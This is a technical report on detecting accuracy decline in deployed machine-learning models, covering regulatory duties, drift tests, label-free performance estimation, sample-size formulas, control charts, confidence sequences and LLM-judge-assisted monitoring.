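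Weak incentives make the cost of monitoring harder to justify. A vendor that builds monitoring into its product needs customers who will pay for it, and participants said that few rules or rewards push companies to look for harm to other people. A company that looks for problems may also find some it would rather not disclose, and participants noted that organisations have little reason to report incidents and some reason to withhold unflattering information.

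Finally, the necessary information is often split between organisations. The developer knows what data it used to train the model and how it has changed the model since, while the operator sees the users and sometimes the outcomes. Neither can easily tell whether accuracy fell because of a new version of the model or a change in the people it serves. Trade secrets, privacy law and customer contracts can prevent them from sharing this information. Zillow was an exception because it had the model, the price data and the houses.

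The report lists what participants and authors think the obstacles are, but it doesn't measure how many operators face each one or which matters most. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care more about it than most operators do, so they may underestimate lack of interest as an obstacle. The authors were thinking mainly of generative AI, though they consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

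### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make monitoring a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can get credit. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the deployer, the Act's term for an operator, to monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and pass relevant information back to the provider. If both sides comply, this should reduce the problem of split information.

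Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Some of those laws, including the one on medical devices, have their own monitoring rules.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an old model unchanged and might never have a duty to monitor it, even though unchanged models can still degrade, as EuroSCORE did.

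The US FDA has for years encouraged manufacturers to track how their devices perform in real use. In its January 2021 action plan, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, the agency expected "real-world performance monitoring by manufacturers". But this expectation is not a general legal duty to measure accuracy after launch. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

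The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it will update a model and test each update. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which could make it easier to fix a model that has got worse. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and such a plan was reported for 28 of them (16.7%), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. This is again a count of documents, and it doesn't show how many manufacturers planned to monitor their models.

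US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls of 5.8%, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because they include only problems that somebody noticed and reported.

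The reports are also poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and what remained was often vague, inaccurate or misleading. The database did not record whether a model's training data resembled the patients it was now assessing, and a mismatch between the two causes many declines. It also relies on someone recognising a single harmful event and connecting it to the device. If a model that used to miss 10 cancers in every 100 starts to miss 15, each missed cancer looks like the kind of error the model always made, so only someone who counts them over time will notice the change.

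## Can decline be detected before the true outcomes are known?

Operators can detect only some kinds of decline before the true outcomes are known. They can often tell within hours or days that a model's inputs have changed, and with some assumptions can estimate how much accuracy the model has lost as a result. But if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, no amount of input data can reveal the change.

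### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to measure how far an input has moved. An analyst divides the input, such as the size of a loan, into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin at release (p) with the share now (q):

PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

A bin whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and any other bin adds a positive amount. Suppose that half of a lender's loans were below $10,000 at release and that 75% are now. Then:

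PSI = (0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75 / 0.50) + (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25 / 0.50) = 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27

Many lenders would investigate, because they treat any value above 0.2 as a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this threshold as a rule of thumb with no known error rate. The index also does not adjust for the number of cases. With only 20 loans in each period, it would average about 0.1 even if nothing had changed.

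A two-sample test accounts for the number of cases, because it estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. For a single input, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the value at which the shares of old and new cases below it differ most. For many inputs at once, analysts often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which converts each case into a list of features and measures the distance between the old and new averages.

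Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used MMD to compare old and new chest X-rays. They pooled 200 old images and 200 new ones, then 999 times split the pool at random into two groups of 200 and measured the gap between the groups. If the gap between the old and new images is larger than nearly all of the random ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

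An operator can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as Cai and colleagues did to find the mix of cases that two periods share. The operator trains it on some of the cases and tests it on the rest. If half of the test cases come from each period and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it is right on 62 of 100, the inputs have probably changed, because random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

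All of these tests need enough data, and the amount depends on what has changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, artificially changed the mix of patients in a collection of 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. With 4,000 images in each sample, their most sensitive detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it did not reliably detect an increase in the share of men, even at the largest change they tried. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

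Large changes in a system's inputs are easier to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a monitor that, in a simulation with 100 images a day, could detect when children's chest X-rays began to replace adults'.

### Large shifts can be harmless and small ones harmful

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 5% of small loans and 5% of large ones. The shift towards small loans then does not reduce accuracy, despite a PSI of 0.27. Suppose instead that the model is wrong about 90% of one unusual kind of loan and 5% of all others, and that the unusual kind rises from 1% to 5% of loans. PSI for that change is only 0.07, but the overall error rate rises from 5.9% to 9.3%. An alarm set at 0.2 would alert the operator only to the first change, which did not affect accuracy.

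Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of Covid-19 in the X-rays, after a delay, while the model's AUROC hardly changed. But that AUROC was an average over 14 conditions, so it could have hidden losses in some of them. In their artificial tests, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

Some shifts in hospital records coincided with worse predictions. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector applied MMD to the model's outputs. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage. It did find shifts at another hospital when the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. After those shifts, AUROC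 fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and after the BNP shift it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The size of these losses is uncertain because the published margins appear to cover only differences between five training runs, not chance differences between patients.

Whether a shift was detected also depended on the comparison period. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift for the pandemic, but with a 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

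Badea and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish detectable changes from harmful ones. They distorted X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them, rotating them and lowering their contrast, and gave them to two existing neural network classifiers. One monitor tracked each network's internal representation, the 1,024 numbers it converts an image into. Another tracked the network's outputs for five diseases.

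They also made changes that could not affect any prediction. The network's last layer calculates the outputs z from the internal list h:

z = Wh + b

Here W and b are fixed numbers. If a change v to the list h satisfies Wv = 0, the outputs stay the same, because W(h + v) + b = Wh + b. Many such changes exist because the last layer combines 1,024 numbers into only a few outputs.

| Monitor | Distorted images flagged | Changes with no effect on outputs flagged | False alarm rate on unchanged images |
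|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | 97% | 6 of 6 | 3% to 7% |
| Outputs | 52% | 0 of 6 | 3% to 7% |

The first monitor correctly detected a change in all six cases, but an operator who took its alarms as evidence of degradation would have been wrong every time. The false alarm rates are rough estimates, since each is based on one or two alarms in 30 tests.

Badea and colleagues tested whether a larger signal means more harm, measuring harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. They predicted the harm from each kind of distortion using results from the other kinds. Predictions based on the average change in the model's probabilities were off by 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm. Signals from the model's internal representation did no better than the guess. But for losses in AUROC, an internal signal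 did best, and the change in probabilities did worse than guessing. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor.

The distortions were artificial, and both classifiers fell below the study's own minimum standard, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. For the changes that had no effect on outputs, the result was the same with two better networks, whose AUROCs were about 0.77, so the mismatch between detection and harm doesn't seem to depend on weak models.

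### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the probability of the answer they choose is their confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. If 60 of 100 cases have a confidence of 90% and the other 40 have a confidence of 70%, the expected accuracy is 82%. If only 30 of the next 100 cases are at 90% and the rest are at 70%, the expected accuracy falls to 76%. The operator can calculate this drop before the true outcomes are known.

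The same reasoning works for other measures. For example, the average predicted risk among flagged patients estimates positive predictive value. Solozobov describes a NannyML tool of this kind as the main open-source method in industry.

Average confidence is often wrong after a shift, because neural networks that are well calibrated on familiar data tend not to be on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

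1. Start with labelled data from before release, on which the model is right, say, 80% of the time.
2. Find the confidence level that 20% of those cases fall below, for example 0.65.
3. Count how many new cases fall below 0.65. If 35% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The method works if the number of cases below the threshold matches the number the model gets wrong, both at release and after the shift, even if they aren't the same cases. This match isn't guaranteed, but on a range of image and language datasets the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those from earlier methods. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) reports a further improvement from first counting any input very unlike the training data as an error, whatever the model's confidence.

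Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The earlier pneumonia example shows why. In that example, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of other patients. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and a model diagnoses it in everyone who coughs. At release, 26% of patients cough, and the model classifies 90% of all patients correctly. Later, half of the patients cough.

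| What happened | Share who cough | Share with pneumonia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 26% | 20% | 90% |
| Covariate shift: more coughing patients, same risk for each | 50% | 36% | 83% |
| Label shift: more pneumonia, same symptoms | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The last two rows have identical inputs, so any method that uses only inputs must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one. The operator has to know something about the cause, such as whether there is an outbreak of pneumonia.

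These methods can fail completely when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, an estimate based on EuroSCORE's probabilities would have overstated deaths as much as the score itself did. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents its method, which combines several measures of confidence, as a practical aid rather than a guarantee of safe use. It suggests that operators treat large disagreements between those measures as a warning that the shift may be more severe than the method can handle.

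Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, and to monitor the share of cases the second model flags. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, found that the second model needn't be very accurate, as long as it separates most cases with large errors from those with small ones. In tests on four datasets, these models explained less than 30% of the variation in error. Still, they caught 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually at least three quarters of the cases they flagged did have large errors.

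Amoukou and colleagues also address repeated testing. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every day on new data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Their method instead limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. The limit holds only if there is no rise in the share of cases that look difficult but that the model gets right. A new group of patients who look unusual but are easy to diagnose could break that assumption.

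### Training models to disagree

Suppose a hospital trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52. The training data include many 40-year-olds, so models that fit the data well will make similar predictions for a new 40-year-old patient. But two models that fit the data equally well may make opposite predictions for an 80-year-old. Such disagreement is a sign that the training data are no longer enough to determine the answer.

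Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. The operator trains new models to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new cases. Agreement takes priority, so with 20 new cases, each disagreement has 1/21 the weight of one training case, and all 20 together count for less than a single mistake on the training data. The operator then repeats this with a batch of old cases that the model never trained on. If the new models disagree with the deployed one much more often on the new batch than on the old one, the test raises an alarm.

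Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every check, which is a problem if the data are private medical records. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, D3M, that needs neither. It requires a deployed model whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. Before release, D3M draws many batches of old cases, samples many versions of the predictions for each batch, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model's main prediction. After release, it does the same for new batches and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the old batches. A hospital probably couldn't add D3M to a finished product it had bought, because the model must be built with this last layer.

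Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10, 20 and 50 new cases. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 10%, so a figure near 10% is no better than chance.

| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
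| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Classifier for old and new cases | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |
| MMD | 9%, 12%, 27% | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% |

The disagreement methods clearly did better on the photographs, where the new images closely resembled the old ones. On the heart disease records with 50 cases, the simple classifier beat both. D3M's results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points.

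A method that raised an alarm at every shift would do well in that table, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harmless shift. They trained a model on hospital admissions from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-year periods. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the alternatives. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to a group that included older patients, performance clearly dropped and every method detected the shift. D3M's main advantage on these hospital records was that it raised fewer needless alarms.

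The methods are still changing. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different way to train models to disagree and tests it within Detectron. The new method is equivalent to the original when there are only two possible answers, so it matters only for models that choose among three or more.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that the deployed model is wrong. It might be right about every 80-year-old by luck, or because the relation it learned from younger patients also holds for older ones.

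### A change that no input monitor can detect

Comparing inputs, estimating accuracy from confidence and measuring disagreement all fail when P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes but P(X), the mix of inputs, doesn't. The proof is short:

1. A monitor without new labels receives only inputs. The model's scores, its confidence and the predictions of other models trained on old data all depend on those inputs alone.
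2. Whether the monitor raises an alarm is therefore a function of the batch of inputs it receives, perhaps with some random numbers added.
3. If P(X) hasn't changed, every possible batch is exactly as likely as it was before.
4. The batches that trigger an alarm are therefore exactly as likely too, so the chance of an alarm is the same before and after the change.

The chance of an alarm before the change is the false alarm rate. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% will therefore catch 5% of such changes by chance, and neither more data nor a better formula can improve on that. When the engineers in the earlier factory example halved the defect rate of one product, the mix of products could not have revealed the change. The proof treats cases as independent, but it also works for a linked series of inputs whose overall pattern stays the same.

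Two studies by Solozobov show the same limit in software. In the fraud study, which used 590,540 online transactions, the monitors flagged every monthly window in which Solozobov had added noise to the inputs, whether or not the outcomes had also changed. They missed every window in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. Each test had only five windows, so the perfect detection rate is limited evidence.

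Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeated the exercise with 1.37 million loans, reversing the recorded outcome of up to 25% of them. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before, as they had to, since the inputs were identical. Solozobov presents this as a check that the software works as the theory predicts. The test doesn't show how often real changes leave the inputs untouched.

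Such changes may rarely occur alone. A new disease or a recession usually alters the inputs as well, so an input monitor may go off at the right time even though it can't detect the harmful part of the change. Fraud is more worrying, because criminals have a reason to make their transactions look ordinary.

The loan study also had the opposite problem of constant alarms. Its model was built from 2008 data, and borrowers changed so much that all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012, even before Solozobov made any artificial changes. The monitors therefore couldn't signal a new problem in those years. One monitor was probably in alarm from the start, because it was already over its fixed limit in 2009, when the model's scores had hardly changed since 2008.

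The fraud study includes a map of what different signals can detect.

| Signal | Change in the mix of inputs | Change in the relation to outcomes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Strong | None | Scores can stay the same while their meaning changes |
| Distribution of inputs | Strong | None | Flags harmless changes |
| Model's confidence | Moderate | Weak | The model can be confident and wrong |
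| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | All the models can fail in the same way |
| Manual reviews, refusals and complaints | Weak | Moderate | Policy and staffing also affect them |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Weak | Moderate | Early outcomes may not be typical |
| Substitute labels from other sources | Moderate | Moderate | Substitutes can be wrong |

The ratings are Solozobov's own judgement, and the experiments covered only the first three rows. The ratings for confidence and disagreement need qualifying because, by the proof above, neither signal can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes unless the inputs change too or one of the models has learned from newer outcomes. A bank that regularly trains a rival model on recent fraud cases would meet the second condition, but it would then be using labels.

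### Missing fields, late data and alert rates

Simple checks on the data feed avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose a laboratory result is normally missing for about 20 of 1,000 patients a day. If it is missing for 40 one day, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the operator knows which field to investigate. A general test on all the inputs might need far more data and would give less idea of where to look. Checking when each reading entered the system can reveal late data in the same way. Both missing and late data seem worth tracking, because calibration fell as they increased in Kopanitsa's study of four hospital systems.

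Guan and colleagues point out that missing data can cause sudden failures as well as gradual decline, and that a system may fill a gap with a default value. Counting blank fields would miss such gaps, so an operator should also look for a single value that suddenly becomes much more common. A missing field does no harm if the model hardly uses it, but investigating one takes little effort.

The rate of alerts is another signal that is easy to monitor. It revealed the effect of the X-ray software upgrades in Scotland, but it can also change because the patients have changed, as happened when Covid-19 reached US hospitals.

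*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a way to adjust for this. For each scan, a separate model estimates the chance of a positive AI result from details such as the patient's age and sex. A running total tracks how the actual results differ from these estimates. When the method is set to detect a doubling in the odds of a positive result, a scan with an expected chance of 10% adds about 0.60 to the total if it is positive and subtracts about 0.10 if it is negative. In the usual version of this method, the total never goes below zero. It tends to stay low while the AI behaves as expected and to climb if the odds have doubled. Its designers have so far tested the service only in simulation. A real outbreak that affected all ages equally would still look like a fault in the AI.

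Alert rates come from the model's outputs, so the proof applies to them too. Some systems also fix their alert rate by design, which makes it useless for detecting decline. The veterans' risk score always flags the top tenth of patients, so its alert rate couldn't change when its positive predictive value fell.

Staff and customers often know something that the model doesn't, so their reactions can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A doctor who overrides a warning has seen the patient, and a customer who complains about a blocked payment knows it was genuine. However, these reactions arrive days or weeks late, and staff may also override more warnings because they are busier or the rules have changed.

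Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This makes sense if labels are expensive, since an alarm is a good reason to check a sample of cases early. But an operator who checks outcomes only after an alarm could miss a change that doesn't affect the inputs, so some checks have to follow a fixed schedule.

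## How many checked outcomes does a reliable alarm need?

An operator whose model was right 90% of the time at release needs about 670 labelled cases to detect a fall to 87% reliably, and about 5,700 to detect a fall to 89%. Those numbers are for a single check, and the operator needs more labels to check every week or to monitor several groups of people. Some labels arrive years late or never.

### The cost of detecting small declines

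The figures come from a formula that factories use to test whether a production line makes too many defective items. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives it as follows, where p0 is the error rate at release and p1 is the higher error rate that the operator wants to detect:

N = [(a × √(p0(1 − p0)) + b × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

The number a sets the false alarm rate and is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The number b sets the chance of detecting a real decline of that size and is 0.842 for a chance of 80%. For a rise in errors from 10% to 13%:

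N = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03]² ≈ 670

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the error rates, detecting a decline a third as large takes nearly nine times as many labels. The formula also assumes the accuracy at release is known exactly. If the operator estimated it from a test set the same size as the new sample, each would need about 1,400 cases.

Checking subgroups separately multiplies the number of labels needed. A hospital that wants to detect the same three-point fall in each of ten patient groups needs 6,700 labels in total. Ten independent tests also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening each test to a false alarm rate of 0.5% brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the total to about 12,400 labels. For operators with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that limit the share of alarms that are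 false, a looser standard than avoiding false alarms altogether.

If a decline is concentrated in one group, though, checking that group can save labels. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which takes about 5,700 labels to detect. A test within the group needs only about 25 labels. If the hospital labels patients at random and uses only those in the group, it needs about 500 labels to get those 25. Either way, the hospital has to know in advance which group to check.

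Measures that depend on rare outcomes need far more cases. If Google's breast-screening system went from catching 54% of cancers to catching 44%, detecting the drop would take about 150 cancers by the same formula. Finding that many would mean following nearly 9,000 women for 39 months.

### Checking every week

Testing weekly instead of daily only delays the false alarms that come with repeated tests. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a year of independent weekly tests has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93). Tests that reuse earlier labels overlap, which lowers this figure, but repeating them still raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) repeated a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate as new simulated data arrived, and the chance of a false alarm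 quickly exceeded 10%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. But each test then needs about 1,640 labels instead of 670. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this correction is too strict when the tests share data, because it ignores the overlap.

Factories have long used control charts for repeated checks. On the simplest kind, a Shewhart chart, the operator plots each week's error rate and investigates any point above a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above normal. With 100 labels a week and a normal error rate of 10%, one standard deviation is three percentage points, so the limit is 19%. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that these charts detect large shifts quickly. They are slow to detect small ones because each point uses only that week's labels.

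A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps the same kind of running total as the FAMOS service for scans and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13%, the operator subtracts 11.5% from each week's error rate and adds the result to the total. The midpoint between the two rates, here 11.5%, is the best choice for a shift of known size, according to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*.

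The table gives approximate averages for 100 labels a week, assuming that weekly error rates are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the decline. Detection delay is the time from the start of degradation until the operator recognises it.

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Detection delay for a rise to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| One week above 19% | 14 years | 44 weeks |
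| Running total above 14.3 points | 14 years | 10 weeks |
| Running total above 9 points | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| Running total above 6 points | 9 months | 4 to 5 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects a change more than four times as fast as the Shewhart chart for the same number of false alarms. Once an operator has switched to CUSUM, if the supply of labels is fixed, they can shorten the detection delay only by accepting more false alarms. If the model assesses 2,000 patients a week, a 10-week delay means about 600 extra errors.

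These averages are right only if the operator knows the normal error rate and how much weekly results vary. Newer methods need fewer assumptions.

### Bounds that hold at every check

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate if the operator calculates it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true error rate. The operator can therefore check as often as they like without raising the false alarm rate.

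One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that a model's error rate is above 10%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.30, and each right one by 0.967. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 1.30 + 0.9 × 0.967 ≈ 1. Mathematicians call the gambler's money in a fair game a martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that this money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

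If the error rate is 13% from the start, the money reaches £20 after about 650 labels on average, or about 120 if the rate is 20%. To get a confidence sequence, the operator runs a similar bet against every possible error rate and rules out each rate whose bet has reached £20. The lowest rate not yet ruled out is a lower bound on the true error rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to raise an alarm only when a shift does enough harm. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, calculates an upper bound U on the error rate at release, and updates a lower bound L on the error rate in use after each label or batch of labels. The alarm goes off when:

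L > U + ε

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about how the data shift, and it works for any loss with a fixed range, such as the Brier score.

Both bounds make the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 test cases from before release, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another 5 points. The error rate in use therefore had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured rate before new labels could trigger an alarm, however many were collected. A larger test set before release would have reduced that gap.

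Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the image. Moving the digits looks like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently caused enough errors to trigger an alarm.

The method detects a decline more slowly if the model has worked well for a long time. When the data keep changing, L bounds the average error rate since monitoring began, so good early results offset later bad ones. Similarly, the gambler's £1 has typically shrunk to about a penny after 1,000 labels at an error rate of 10%, and detecting a rise to 13% then takes about 1,600 labels instead of 650.

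The usual remedy is to keep starting new tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts one at every step and raises an alarm when any test does. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. If each test has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 steps. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes a method that operators can set up to provide either guarantee.

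### Separating harmless shifts from changed relationships

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses betting, but the gambler bets on how unusual the model's errors are. It gives each new labelled case a p-value, the share of cases in the comparison set on which the model made a larger error. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects larger errors can place a bet that multiplies their money by 1.5 − p after each case. An unusually bad prediction (p = 0.05) multiplies the money by 1.45, and an unusually good one (p = 0.95) multiplies it by 0.55.

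The standard version of this method raises an alarm at any lasting change, even an improvement. WATCH avoids some of these alarms by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a hospital begins to see more young adults, whose sepsis risk is easier to predict. WATCH then compares the model's errors on these patients mainly with its errors on earlier young adults, and finds nothing unusual.

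A separate monitor checks only the inputs and triggers the reweighting. It also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both monitors go off, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor goes off, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

On medical spending data, WATCH detected a change in that relation after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts, with delays of 102 and 111 cases. Also with restarts, the delays were 156 and 154 cases on bicycle-rental data and 143 and 193 on superconductor data. All these tests assumed that the operator had a label for every case.

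Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise the standard martingale method's speed. In their simulations, it also responded similarly to harmful and harmless gradual drift, and it missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case. WATCH's reweighting helps with shifts in the inputs, but WATCH has no setting for how much change to tolerate. With enough labels, it should therefore raise an alarm even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too little to matter. It is better suited to finding out why a model has changed than to deciding whether the change is large enough to act on.

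### Letting another model supply most of the labels

If an operator can afford only a few true labels, another model can supply rough ones for the remaining cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to correct the second model's bias. Call the second model the judge. At each step, the estimated error rate is:

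estimate = η × (judged error rate, unlabelled cases) + (true error rate, labelled cases) − η × (judged error rate, labelled cases)

η (eta) is the weight given to the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds errors in 8% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 cases with true labels, the judge finds errors in 9%, but the true error rate is 14%. The judge's rate is 5 points too low on the labelled cases, so the estimate is 8 + (14 − 9) = 13%.

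The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same mix. A good judge makes it more precise. Suppose the judge catches 16 of the 28 true errors among the 200 cases and wrongly reports errors in two others. The standard error is then 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the true labels alone, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 350 would without the judge. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the best value of η is zero, and the method uses only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues update η from recent data.

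They combine these estimates with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. In their main experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, so the number of steps before an alarm equals the number of true labels used.

| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with a judge as well | True labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 | About 40 |
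| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 | About 30 |

The saving was only about 5% of the labels, although the delay between the error rate passing the limit and the alarm fell by 20% in the image task and 12% in the language task. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image task. Better judges led to earlier alarms. In the language task, where the judge was another language model, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The total false alarm allowance was 25%, and a stricter one would have delayed all the alarms.

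The savings are smaller than the 200-label example might suggest, partly because the correction widens the range of each step's possible estimates, from between 0 and 1 with true labels alone to between −1 and 2 with η at 1. A bound that holds for any data must allow for that wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the judge speeds up detection only if its extra precision outweighs the effect of the wider range.

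A judge that isn't checked against true labels can be badly wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing a few examples of accepted and rejected answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark, although the answers were the same. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. An operator who changed the judge's examples could mistake the resulting change in measured accuracy for a change in the model being judged.

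### Choosing which cases to label

Operators can also reduce the number of labels they need by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of cases, and 80% of its errors fall among the tenth of cases where it is least confident. If the operator labels 250 cases from that tenth and 250 from the rest, then weights each group by its true size, the estimated error rate is as precise as one from about 980 random labels. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, develops a more general version of this approach at Amazon. It can work even if the operator guesses poorly where the errors are, although extremely bad guesses may reduce the gains.

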